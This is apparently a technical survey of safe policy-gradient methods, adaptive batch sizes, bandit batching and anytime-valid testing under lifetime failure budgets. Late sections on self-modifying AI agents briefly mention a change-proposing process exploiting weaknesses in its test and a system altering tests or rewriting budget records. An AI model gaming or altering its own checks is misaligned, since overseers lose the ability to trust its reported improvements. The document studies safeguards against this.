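In their 2019 work on safe policy gradients, Papini and colleagues choose the batch size and step size together so that a mathematical bound guarantees an improvement without a separate safety test. Each new policy must be at least as good as the last with probability at least 1 − δ, so the minimum acceptable performance rises with each update.

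The method applies to policies with adjustable numerical parameters. The gradient consists of the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and it gives the direction of fastest improvement. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy for N trajectories, computes a gradient estimate g and adds α·g to the parameters, where α is the step size. The trajectories come from the current policy, so the estimate needs no reweighting.

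### Four times the smallest useful batch

An update can fail because the slope changes along the way and the step overshoots, or because the estimate g is wrong.

The smoothness constant L limits the overshoot. It is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the parameters move. If the algorithm knew the exact gradient, of length ‖g‖, a step of size α would gain at least

α‖g‖² − α²L‖g‖²/2.

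This is largest at α = 1/L, where the guaranteed gain is ‖g‖²/(2L).

With an estimated gradient, the error is at most ε/√N with probability at least 1 − δ. The number ε depends on δ and on how noisy the trajectories are. In the worst case, the error points exactly against the update, and the guaranteed gain falls to

α‖g‖(‖g‖ − ε/√N) − α²L‖g‖²/2.

If N is at most N₀ = ε²/‖g‖², the term in brackets is zero or negative, and no step size guarantees an improvement. This is because the error could be as long as the gradient estimate, so the true gradient could be zero.

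With a larger batch, the best step size is (1 − √(N₀/N))/L, and the guaranteed gain is

(1 − √(N₀/N))² · ‖g‖²/(2L).

The guaranteed gain from an update keeps growing with N, so maximizing it would mean collecting data forever. But the system runs the old policy while it collects, so Papini and colleagues maximize the guaranteed gain per trajectory instead. With u = √(N₀/N), the gain per trajectory is proportional to u²(1 − u)², which is largest at u = 1/2. The best batch size is therefore 4N₀, with a step size of 1/(2L) and a guaranteed gain of ‖g‖²/(8L) per update.

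| Batch | Best step size | Guaranteed gain, relative to an exact gradient | Guaranteed gain per trajectory, relative to the best batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₀ | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2N₀ | 0.29/L | 9% | 69% |
| 4N₀ | 0.50/L | 25% | 100% |
| 8N₀ | 0.65/L | 42% | 84% |
| 16N₀ | 0.75/L | 56% | 56% |
| 100N₀ | 0.90/L | 81% | 13% |

A batch twice the best size loses 16% of the gain per trajectory, while a batch half the best size loses 31%. An operator who is unsure of N₀ should therefore err toward a somewhat larger batch.

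Papini and colleagues also considered fixing the batch size and adapting only the step size, but they advise against it. Once N₀ exceeds the fixed batch size, the operator has to stop learning or collect more data anyway. A batch large enough to avoid this would waste data in the early rounds, when a smaller one would do.

### Six updates in the advertising example

Suppose each trajectory is a single visit, and the policy has one parameter θ and shows B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which starts at 20%. The click rate is 3% plus p times 3%, so its slope with respect to θ is 0.03·p(1 − p), which is 0.0048 at the start. The slope changes by at most L = 0.0029 per unit of θ.

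To estimate the slope, the algorithm counts each click on B as 1 − p and each click on A as −p, and averages over all visits. The variance of one visit's contribution is at most 0.0115 for any p. Chebyshev's inequality with δ = 5% gives ε² = 0.0115/0.05 = 0.23. N₀ is therefore 0.23/0.0048², or about 10,000 visits, and the best batch is about 40,000. The step size is 1/(2L) = 173, so the update raises θ by 0.83, which increases the share of visits that show B to 36%.

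The next table continues from there. It assumes that every estimated slope equals the true one.

| Update | Visits that show B | Batch | Guaranteed gain in click rate (percentage points) | Actual gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% → 36% | 40,000 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 36% → 66% | 19,000 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 66% → 86% | 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 86% → 92% | 71,000 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
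| 5 | 92% → 94% | 189,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 94% → 96% | 366,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The batches shrink at first because the slope is steepest when the policy shows both advertisements equally often. They then grow quickly, and the sixth update takes more data than the first five together. Halving the slope quadruples the best batch size and cuts the guaranteed gain to a quarter, so the gain per trajectory falls by a factor of 16. Updates therefore become rarer as the policy approaches the optimum. This matters little here, because after the sixth update the click rate is only 0.13 percentage points below that of always showing B.

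For the first update, a safety test based on a t-test of the difference between the two policies would pass after about 1,000 visits, compared with 40,000 here. A factor of four in this gap comes from using 4N₀ instead of N₀, and most of the rest comes from Chebyshev's inequality. But the test only checks a candidate that the algorithm has already found with other data, while the 40,000 visits are also used to choose the direction of the change.

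### Does the guarantee cover the whole sequence?

In the 2019 version, the guarantee holds for each update separately. The guarantee relies on Chebyshev's inequality, so splitting one failure budget among K updates again requires every batch to be K times as large. The six updates above would then take 4.2 million visits instead of about 700,000.

The 2019 algorithm's stopping rule also has a problem. The best batch size depends on g, which is computed from the batch itself. The algorithm therefore adds one trajectory at a time, recomputes g and stops as soon as N reaches 4ε²/‖g‖². But the error bound holds for a batch size chosen in advance, and this rule is more likely to stop when g is large by chance, which is also when the error is likely to be large. In the advertising example, Chebyshev's inequality with a 5% failure probability allows for an error of about 4.5 standard deviations,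 so the extra failures would probably be rare, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Papini and colleagues fixed both problems in the 2022 journal version. They replaced Chebyshev's inequality with an exponential bound, which makes ε² proportional to d·ln(6/δ), where d is the number of parameters. If the operator knows the number of updates in advance, they split the lifetime budget equally among them. Otherwise, they use the same shrinking schedule as Wu and colleagues' tests. The batch size then grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

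For the stopping rule, they divide each update's share again, giving the ith check 1/(i(i + 1)) of it, so that the union bound covers every possible stopping point. They also prove that the expected batch size is finite as long as the true gradient isn't zero. An algorithm that keeps collecting data at an exact optimum does no harm, because no improvement is possible there.

The exponential bound isn't better for a single update. To show this, we need constants that an operator could calculate, but the values of L and the variance in the example depend on the true click rates, which the operator doesn't know. Papini and colleagues give formulas that need only the largest possible reward, the discount factor, the trajectory length and a few facts about the policy. For the advertising policy, these formulas give L = 1.5, about 520 times the true value, and a variance limit of 1, 87 times the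 limit used above. The next table shows the first batch size for a 5% lifetime budget, if the operator could choose it in advance.

| Updates that share the budget | Chebyshev's inequality | Exponential bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 million | 6.6 million |
| 10 | 35 million | 9.8 million |
| 100 | 350 million | 13 million |
| 1,000 | 3.5 billion | 16 million |

With the exponential bound, going from one update to 1,000 makes the batch only 2.4 times as large. Checking after every visit has a larger effect, increasing the batch for a single update from 6.6 million visits to about 56 million. Papini and colleagues also allow checks after groups of trajectories, and one check per million visits would reduce the batch to 15 million.

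The general constants are the bigger obstacle. With L = 1.5, the first update would raise the share of visits that show B from 20% to only 20.03%, too small a gain to justify collecting millions of visits. Papini and colleagues acknowledge that their constants can be very large and would make the method too cautious for most problems of interest.

The batch size is also proportional to d, so a policy with a thousand parameters needs a thousand times as much data as a policy with one parameter, for a gradient of the same length. Papini and colleagues give only a preliminary analysis of what a smoothness constant would require for neural networks.

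### What happened when they ran it

The journal version includes two experiments. The first is a control task in which the policy must steer a single number to zero with small corrections. The policy has one parameter, and the researchers could calculate its performance exactly, so they could see directly whether an update made it worse. They divided a 5% lifetime budget among the updates. Performance, averaged over five runs, rose steadily throughout.

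They also tried a step size of 1/L, the largest constant step size that keeps the guarantee with these batches. Learning was faster at first, but the step size of 1/(2L) led to higher performance in the long run. This supports maximizing the guaranteed gain per trajectory, at least on this task.

In the second experiment, the policy balanced a pole on a moving cart. Papini and colleagues relaxed the requirement so that a new policy only had to keep a set share of the best performance so far. By their formula, the shares were 10%, 20% and 40%, although they once describe the 10% setting as a floor at 90% of the best performance. The lifetime budget was 20%. Looser requirements led to faster learning, and the batch size appeared to level off.

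For comparison, they ran an ordinary policy gradient method with the same step size, a fixed batch of 100 trajectories and no safety guarantee. Its performance didn't fluctuate much either. So on this task, the small step size was apparently enough to prevent bad updates, and the larger batches only slowed learning.

### The first adaptive batches

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli had already maximized the gain per trajectory in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (2017), for policies that draw their actions from a normal distribution. Each of their updates changes only the parameter with the steepest estimated slope.

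The best batch in that paper is about 12.7 times the smallest useful one, instead of four times. The step is about a third of the best step with an exact gradient, and the guaranteed gain is 16% of the gain with an exact gradient, instead of 25%. The printed formula for the gain seems to lack a constant factor, but the paper's more general bound gives this figure. The rule is more cautious because it counts the estimation error twice, once to reduce the expected gain and once to increase the penalty for overshooting. The later derivation leaves the error out of the penalty, since the size of the parameter change is known exactly.

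The extra caution doesn't make the 2017 guarantee stronger. In the journal version, Papini and colleagues point out that this guarantee rests on a 2013 bound that strictly covers only a step along the true gradient, which the algorithm doesn't know. They consider their own theorem the first rigorous guarantee for steps along an estimated gradient.

The 2017 experiments used a control task much like the later one, also with a single parameter. Before trying adaptive batches, the researchers fixed the batch and step sizes and measured how often an update improved the policy. Each run started close to the optimum and used a million trajectories. The next table shows the share of updates that improved the policy when its actions had a standard deviation of 0.5.

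| Step size | Batch of 10,000 | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 73% | 51% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 82% | 56% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 84% | 58% |

With batches of 100, updates near the optimum improved the policy only slightly more than half the time, even with the smallest steps. This fits the theory, in which no step size can guarantee an improvement when the batch is smaller than N₀. But a large batch doesn't help if the step is too long. When the standard deviation of the actions was 1, only 24% of updates with the largest batch and the largest step improved the policy.

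Even if 99% of updates were safe, a lifetime guarantee would not hold. A million trajectories in batches of 10,000 allow about 100 updates, and on average about one of those would make the policy worse.

Papini and colleagues then tested the adaptive method with allowed failure probabilities from 5% to 95% per update, using five runs of 30 million trajectories for each setting. Even at 95% with Chebyshev's inequality, no update made the policy worse. For the same estimated gradient, the batches at 95% are one-nineteenth the size of those at 5%, and the policy improves sooner. The average return over the whole run was −10.6 at 95% and −11.8 at 5% (higher is better).

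They conclude that practitioners can set δ high, because the bounds are so loose. But this gives up the formal lifetime guarantee. With δ at 95%, the union bound reaches 100% at the second update, and the operator has to rely on the bounds being loose. A one-parameter task can't show how loose the bounds would be on other tasks.

The researchers departed from the theory in a second way. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities require the largest possible range of a single trajectory's gradient estimate. The range the researchers could prove was far too wide because it included unrealistic combinations of situations, actions and rewards, so they used the difference between the largest and smallest estimates seen so far.

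| Bound, with δ = 95% | Average return with the proven range | Average return with the observed range |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −11.9 | −9.9 |
| Bernstein | −10.2 | −9.7 |

With the observed range, Hoeffding's inequality went from the worst result of all settings to the second best. But the observed range isn't a valid limit, since a rare trajectory can always fall outside it, so an operator who uses it no longer knows the failure probability. In the later comparison with the 2022 algorithm, the 2017 method used Bernstein's inequality and a 5% lifetime budget. Its performance also rose steadily, but it learned more slowly than the 2022 algorithm, mostly because its steps were usually more than 100 times smaller.

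### Growing batches without a guarantee

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) uses a similar schedule, but to speed up learning. It starts with small batches and enlarges them as the policy settles down. Early in training, each update changes the policy so much that a precise gradient would soon be out of date, and Park expects the noise of small batches to help the system explore. Later, when the policy changes little, larger batches allow finer corrections.

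To decide on the batch size, the algorithm compares the current policy with an earlier one on 2,048 recent game situations.

1. If the two prefer different actions in at least 95% of the situations, the algorithm uses the smallest batch.
2. If they differ in at most 5%, it uses the largest.
3. In between, the batch size depends on the logarithm of that share.

The algorithm recalculates the batch size every 50 updates and gradually moves to the new value. In the standard version, batches grow from 2,048 to 8,192 samples. A sample here is a single step of a game, so these batches contain far fewer trajectories than samples.

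Park tested the method on Atari games with three training runs per setting. In the results table, adaptive batches outscored all three fixed sizes in seven of ten selected games, although Park reports eight in the text. In all seven, their 95% confidence intervals overlap with those of the best fixed size. This is therefore weak evidence that adaptive batches beat a well-chosen fixed size for the standard network.

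It is stronger for larger networks, for which Park let the batches grow to 16,384 samples. Adaptive batches scored higher than a fixed batch of 16,384 in eight of the ten games with ten layers added to the network, and in nine with twenty added. Both methods had the same maximum batch size, which suggests that using it from the start lowered scores.

The gradient noise scale, an older guide to batch size, is the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the gradient. With Chebyshev's inequality, N₀ is this ratio divided by δ. Park measured the noise scale during training and found that, averaged over the ten games, it rose over time. The theory of safe policy gradients predicts this rise as a policy approaches an optimum, and Park observed it in neural networks, for which Papini and colleagues could not yet calculate the constants.

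Setting the batch size by the noise scale produced lower scores than Park's method in seven of the ten games. If the goal is fast learning, policy change may therefore be a better guide to batch size than gradient noise. But policy change can't replace N₀ in a safety guarantee, because the share of changed actions doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. Park's method has no performance floor and no allowed failure probability. It also uses its smallest batches when the policy changes fastest, whereas Papini and colleagues' method allows a small batch only if the estimated gradient is large compared with its possible error.

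## When should the tests take place?

A safe policy gradient method enlarges its batches as the gradient shrinks. An operator who runs separate safety tests has no such rule and has to choose whether to run them at equal intervals, at growing intervals or as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### The price of waiting

While a better candidate policy waits for its test, the system keeps running the old one. The return lost to the delay is the candidate's advantage per trajectory multiplied by the number of trajectories run in the meantime. If a candidate is better by 0.05 per trajectory and waits for 10,000 trajectories, the total loss is 500.

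A small model shows how to choose the interval between tests. Suppose the current policy performs exactly at the floor, and a candidate with a known advantage is available from the start. The operator tests it on a fresh batch every n trajectories until it passes. If N trajectories remain in the system's lifetime, the operator can run up to N/n tests, and each gets an equal share of a 5% failure budget. Each trajectory gives one estimate of the candidate's return, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the operator applies a t-test to these estimates.

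If the interval between tests is short, the candidate rarely passes, because each test has little data and a small share of the budget. A long interval almost always lets it pass the first time but makes it wait longer than necessary. The average wait is the interval n divided by the chance of passing. The next table gives the interval that minimizes this wait, with lifetimes, intervals and waits counted in trajectories.

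| Advantage | Remaining lifetime | Best interval | Average wait | Returns lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 440 | 590 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 1,450 | 2,000 | 99 |
| 0.025 | 100,000 | 4,500 | 6,500 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 19,000 | 29,000 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 940 | 1,400 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 1,950 | 2,600 | 130 |

The best interval between tests depends far more on the advantage than on the lifetime. Halving the advantage makes the interval about three times as long. Making the lifetime ten times as long adds only about 500 trajectories, because the lifetime affects the interval only through the logarithm of each test's share of the budget.

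Waiting also loses a larger share of what a small advantage could earn. Over a lifetime of 100,000 trajectories, an advantage of 0.1 could earn 10,000, and waiting loses less than 1% of that. An advantage of 0.01 could earn 1,000, and waiting loses 29% of it.

The interval doesn't have to be exact. An interval half or twice as long as the best one makes the average wait about 50% longer. But the operator rarely knows a candidate's advantage in advance, and a large error can prevent a better candidate from ever passing. With an interval of 1,450, which suits an advantage of 0.05, a candidate with an advantage of 0.01 has only about a 40% chance of ever passing.

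### Doubling the batch each time

Growing intervals suit an operator who doesn't know the advantage. Large improvements can pass early on small batches, and smaller ones can pass later on large batches. The simplest schedule doubles the batch each time. If the first batch has 100 trajectories, ten tests cover a lifetime of 100,000, with the last batch cut slightly short. With a failure budget of 5%, each test gets 0.5%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives these half-widths:

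| Test | Batch | Trajectories so far | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 6,400 | 12,700 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 25,600 | 51,100 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 48,900 | 100,000 | 0.007 |

With 1,000 equal tests of 100 trajectories, each test would have a half-width of 0.22. A single test at the end of the lifetime would have a half-width of 0.004, not much narrower than that of the last doubling test. But a test at the end has no benefit, because no trajectories remain in which to use the improvement. The last useful doubling test is therefore the ninth, after 51,100 trajectories.

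A candidate available from the start waits for less than four times the smallest batch that would have been enough. The first large enough batch is less than twice that size, and all earlier batches together are smaller than that batch. For example, a candidate with an advantage of 0.05 needs a batch of about 1,060 trajectories. If the data match the true returns, it passes the fifth test, after 3,100 trajectories in total.

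Doubling also helps when the operator doesn't know how long the system will run. A lifetime ten times as long needs only three or four more tests, so each test's share of the budget doesn't have to shrink much. If the kth test gets δ/(k(k + 1)), the tenth test gets 0.045% and needs 45% more data than it would with an equal share.

The disadvantage is that late improvements have to wait, because each new batch is about as large as all the earlier data combined. A candidate proposed just after the ninth test waits for 48,900 trajectories. If its advantage is 0.05 per trajectory, the wait loses about 2,400 in total return, although 1,060 trajectories would have been enough to test it.

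The operator can reduce this loss by capping the batch size. With a cap of 6,400 trajectories, the lifetime contains 20 tests instead of 10, which widens the bound for any given batch by only 6%. Every candidate then gets its first test within 6,400 trajectories, but candidates with an advantage below about 0.022 will usually fail.

### How few updates are enough?

Research on bandit problems addresses a similar question. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm, including reward lost by waiting. In the batched version, the decision-maker sees results only at the end of each batch, so the number of batches limits the number of updates.

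In *Batched bandit problems* (2015), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues studied bandits with two arms, mainly with clinical trials in mind. Their policy uses both arms equally often until a test shows that one is better, and then uses only that arm. If the decision-maker knows the gap between the arms, a single well-timed test is enough. Otherwise, the best times to test depend on the goal.

Equal batches do badly when the gap is large, because the first batch is much longer than necessary. With T rounds, M batches and a gap of Δ, this adds about TΔ/M to the regret. A schedule whose batches grow by a constant factor, such as the doubling schedule, gives nearly the lowest possible regret for every gap and uses only about log T batches.

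If the goal is only to limit the worst regret over all possible gaps, about log log T batches are enough, and these grow even faster. The worst regret is then roughly T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For 100,000 rounds, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Batches | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst regret | 2,200 | 720 | 460 | 380 | 320 |

In simulations with a gap of 0.1, Perchet and colleagues compared five batches with UCB2, an established algorithm that used about 50 batches. UCB2 usually had less regret, but five batches did better when rewards followed a bell curve and there were 10,000 to 40,000 rounds. Using fewer batches can also shorten a trial by years. They estimate that a trial measuring health six months after treatment would take 1.5 years with their timetable and up to 28 years with UCB2.

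*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends these results to any number of arms and proves that substantially fewer batches would not be enough. It also shows that using results from earlier batches to decide when the next one ends is essentially no better than the best fixed timetable.

Flexible timing helps more when the best choice depends on the situation, such as which visitor is on the website. To match the regret of constant updating in such problems, the method in *Batched Neural Bandits* (2021) needs about √T updates with a fixed timetable and about log T with a flexible one. For T = 100,000 rounds, that is about 316 updates versus 12, ignoring constants. The decision-maker doesn't need to know T in advance either. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) describes a bandit method that sets its batches as it goes and needs at most about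 log T of them, and about log log T on average.

Reinforcement learning can require many more updates, because a policy has to choose well in many different situations. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) considers S situations, A actions and H decisions per trajectory. The minimum number of policy changes needed to keep regret on the order of √T is on the order of HSA·log log T. Their algorithm achieves this by working in stages of increasing length and ruling out clearly inferior policies after each one. It would divide 100,000 trajectories into four stages of about 630, 11,200, 47,400 and 40,700.

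Within each stage, however, the algorithm explores by running many policies. With 100 situations, five actions and ten decisions, HSA is 5,000. If each policy needed its own safety test, the operator would have to run thousands of tests.

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta et al., 2020) counts deployments because someone has to validate each policy before using it. Its method, BREMEN, learns several models of the environment from the logs. It then trains a policy in simulated runs, starting from an imitation of the policy that collected the latest data and limiting the size of each update.

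On four simulated robots, BREMEN learned successful policies from scratch in five to ten deployments, each with 100,000 or 200,000 steps of data. A standard method that changed its policy after every step used 100,000 to 500,000 deployments, although it learned considerably more from the same amount of data. If the tests share one failure budget and use Hoeffding's inequality, each of 100,000 tests would need 2.7 times as much data as each of ten tests.

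A larger batch can't always replace another deployment. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves this for environments described by d features, with H decisions per trajectory and batches of a fixed size. Finding a nearly optimal policy takes on the order of dH deployments if every policy is deterministic, and about H, ignoring logarithmic factors, if policies can choose actions at random.

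The number of deployments depends on H because an algorithm can learn about late decisions only once it has a policy that reaches them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment with several stages. If an early stage doesn't work, patients may leave, and there will be little data about the later stages.

### Few updates and safe updates

None of these results includes a failure budget. Perchet and colleagues' policy uses the worse arm half the time until a test separates the two arms, and in the last batch it picks the arm with the higher average. Their proof also allows a higher error probability the later the gap between the arms becomes detectable. The allowed probability is 4% if the gap becomes detectable after 1,000 of 100,000 rounds, and 40% if it takes 10,000. This is acceptable when the goal is low regret, because the average loss from errors stays in proportion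 to the loss from waiting, but it would not be acceptable under a 5% lifetime limit.

Huang and colleagues sketch a safer version of their problem, in which each deployed policy may perform at most ε worse than the one before it. The system follows a cautious policy on most trajectories and an exploratory one on a small share α, so it needs about 1/α times as much data. Whether it meets the requirement depends on the method that supplies the cautious policy. Even if it does, the permitted losses can add up over many deployments.

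*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents an algorithm that achieves low regret and, with high probability, meets the safety constraint in every deployment. When its estimates are too uncertain, the algorithm falls back on a policy that is known to be safe. Using the safe policy for too long would increase regret, but the number of fallbacks grows only with the logarithm of the number of deployments. This bound doesn't limit how often the algorithm changes policies.

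*Prudent-Banker* (2026) proves that batching makes safety and low regret harder to combine. In the proof, one arm is either slightly better or slightly worse than a safe baseline. Frequent use of that arm causes too much loss if it is worse, and infrequent use causes high regret if it is better. The difficulty depends on the sum of the squared batch lengths, so long batches count heavily. Over 100,000 rounds, this sum is about three times as large for ten batches that double in length as for ten equal ones. Safety here means limiting losses relative to the baseline, not limiting the chance of ever installing a bad policy.

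### Looking repeatedly at one candidate

An operator who wants to test as soon as the evidence suffices has to keep looking at the data. With an ordinary bound, each look counts as another test, even if the candidate and most of the data are the same. If the operator keeps repeating a t-test as data accumulate, a candidate exactly at the floor will eventually pass, because its average will be high enough by chance at one of the looks. Wu and colleagues therefore warn that enlarging the sample after a failed test does not by itself make the next look valid.

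An anytime-valid test avoids this problem because its error probability covers all looks at the data together, however many there are. A betting game shows how this can work.

Suppose each return is either 0 or 1, and the floor is 0.5. The operator starts with one unit of play money. Before each trajectory, the operator bets 10% of the current amount, at even odds, that the return will be 1. The money grows by 10% after a 1 and shrinks by 10% after a 0.

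If the candidate is exactly at the floor, the game is fair and the average amount of money stays at one unit, while for a candidate below the floor the average falls. In both cases, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at 20 would have more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. The operator can therefore check the money after every trajectory and accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20 units. For a failure probability of δ′, the target is 1/δ′.

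If the candidate's true performance is 0.55, reaching 20 units takes about 600 trajectories on average. With Hoeffding's inequality, a half-width of 0.05 requires almost the same number, 599. But the time to reach 20 units depends on the size of the bet. If the operator bets 20% of the money each time, the losses cancel out the gains and the money doesn't grow in the long run. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a fixed bet of 20% was too large to confirm small improvements. In another experiment, they divided the starting money among four bet sizes, from 10% to 75%.

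An operator who doesn't know the candidate's advantage can divide the money among a range of bets. The next table shows the resulting half-widths for returns between 0 and 1 at a failure probability of 5%. The mixture is tuned to work best at around 10,000 trajectories.

| Trajectories so far | Hoeffding, one look planned in advance | Anytime-valid, unlimited looks | Hoeffding, corrected for 100,000 looks |
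|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0047 | 0.0085 |

The anytime-valid half-width is 46% larger than the half-width for a single look at 1,000 trajectories, only 13% larger at 10,000, and 22% larger at 100,000. If the operator treated each of 100,000 looks as a separate test, Hoeffding's half-width would be 2.2 times as large as for a single look.

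The next table compares how many trajectories each timetable takes to accept a candidate that is available from the start, if the data match the true returns. The lifetime is 100,000 trajectories and the failure budget is 5%. The anytime-valid test gets a tenth of the budget, which leaves enough for nine other candidates.

| Advantage | 100 equal tests | 10 equal tests | 10 doubling tests | Anytime-valid test |
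|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 700 | 730 |
| 0.05 | never | 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| 0.02 | never | 10,000 | 25,500 | 8,200 |
| 0.01 | never | never | 100,000 | 32,000 |

The anytime-valid test is the fastest for all but the largest advantage, partly because it keeps all of its data, while the other timetables start each test with a fresh batch.

### Why each new candidate still costs something

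Checking how much money a bet has won doesn't change the amount, but testing another candidate requires a new bet. Money won on the first candidate is evidence only about that candidate, so the operator can't count it toward the second.

Under a lifetime budget of 5%, the operator splits one unit among all candidates and accepts a candidate when its account reaches 20. With ten candidates, each account starts with a tenth of a unit and must grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold, which is the same as giving each candidate a failure probability of 0.5%. For the candidate with a performance of 0.55, the average wait rises from about 600 trajectories to about 1,060.

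*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* likewise divides the failure budget among tests when they start, and later looks use none of it. Several tests can run at once, each using every observation from its own start onward. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that modify themselves, giving each successive proposed change a smaller share of the budget. The full method has no safety proof, because a change can alter the data used to judge it, and the process that proposes changes may learn to exploit weaknesses in the test.

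In reinforcement learning, Tangri and Calliess connect the timing of tests to a lifetime failure budget. Their method, Dejavu, trains candidate policies in a simulator and tests them on real trajectories from the current policy. It checks an anytime-valid bound whenever a new group of trajectories arrives and installs the candidate as soon as the bound meets the safety limit. They prove that the expected number of trajectories grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ′).

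When a test succeeds, Dejavu passes that test's share of the budget on to the next one. In the experiments, the budget for all tests was 7.5%, of which Dejavu's formula gives the first test 1.9%. If the candidate passes, the next test gets 2.7%. If it fails, the next test gets 0.9% and the one after that 0.3%. Like Daedalus, Dejavu keeps its test data after a failure. This doesn't bias later tests, because neither the data nor the test results influence which candidate the simulator produces next.

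A weak candidate could delay the others for a long time, so Dejavu can end a test early. It estimates the fastest rate at which the money could plausibly grow, and stops the test if that rate would not reach the target before the test's data limit. Stopping early may reject a good candidate but can't cause a bad one to be accepted. It saves trajectories, but it doesn't save any of the failure budget.

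Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with a version of Thomas and colleagues' method on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs each. Both stayed safe, but Dejavu earned more reward, and the older method barely improved its policy. The experiment doesn't show how much of Dejavu's advantage came from the timing of the tests, because Dejavu could also train its candidates in a simulator, while the older method had to find them using a fifth of the real data.

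Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, reduce how much of the budget new candidates use by offering a weaker guarantee. Like Cohen and colleagues, they limit only the expected share of bad updates among the accepted ones. After R accepted updates, a test at level δ′ takes only δ′/(R + 1) from the budget, so after nine acceptances a 1% test takes 0.1 percentage points. Their tests of self-modifying AI agents also stop as soon as the evidence suffices. In their experiments, an average of 2.8% of accepted updates made the agent worse, compared with 46% when the agent accepted every change that raised its score.

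## How much improvement is lost when all updates share one failure budget?

A shared failure budget makes every test stricter than it would be on its own, so some real improvements that would have passed at 5% now fail. Wu and colleagues measured this loss by simulating long runs of updates with and without a shared budget. They test each candidate against the current version of the system, so the performance floor moves up with every accepted change. Their standard is also stricter than a floor, because they count a change that makes no difference as a failure.

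Under four conditions, the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is provably at most the budget δ.

1. The operator fixes the candidate, the scoring rule, the test and its share of the budget before seeing any test data.
2. Whatever happened earlier, a candidate that is no better than the current version passes with a probability no higher than that share.
3. The shares add up to at most δ in every possible run, counting failed and interrupted tests.
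4. The system can't change the test, influence the test data or rewrite the record of how much budget is left.

Suppose also that the measure of performance stays the same and the system changes only when a candidate passes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change improves the system, so it never gets worse. Rejecting every candidate also meets this guarantee, so we need to know how much each method improves the system.

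### What a late attempt costs

Wu and colleagues run the candidate and the current version on the same tasks and record the difference in score, which lies between −1 and 1. This is twice the range of a single return, so the batch size formula for Hoeffding's inequality gives four times as much data as before. For a true gain μ, a budget share α_k for attempt k and an acceptable chance β of missing the gain, a batch is large enough if it has more than

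(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

pairs. The next table uses β = 10%, a budget of 5% and shares of 0.05/(k(k + 1)).

| Attempt | Pairs needed for a gain of 0.1 | Pairs needed for a gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Any, at a constant 5% | 2,100 | 8,400 |
| 1st | 2,400 | 9,500 |
| 10th | 3,700 | 14,700 |
| 40th | 4,500 | 18,000 |
| 1,000th | 6,300 | 25,200 |
| 1,000,000th | 9,900 | 39,800 |

For a gain of 0.1, the first 40 attempts together need about 158,000 pairs, compared with 84,000 at a constant 5%. The size of the gain affects the amount of data needed more than the number of earlier attempts does. Confirming a gain of 0.05 on the first attempt takes more data than confirming a gain of 0.1 on the thousandth.

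### Forty rounds of updates to a numerical program

In the first experiment, the system is a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into strips. It has seven settings, from 8 to 64 strips, and its performance is the share of 36 test curves whose areas it estimates to within a fixed tolerance. Each run starts with 16 strips and lasts 40 rounds. In each round, the proposed change is one or two settings up or down.

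A quick screen compares the candidate with the current setting on eight randomly drawn curves. If the candidate does better, it goes on to an anytime-valid test, which can use up to 1,024 pairs. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs at each of two tolerances and compared four ways of deciding.

| Tolerance | Method | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Final performance | Pairs per run |
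|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Shared budget of 5% | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screen only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Test at 5% each time | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Shared budget of 5% | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

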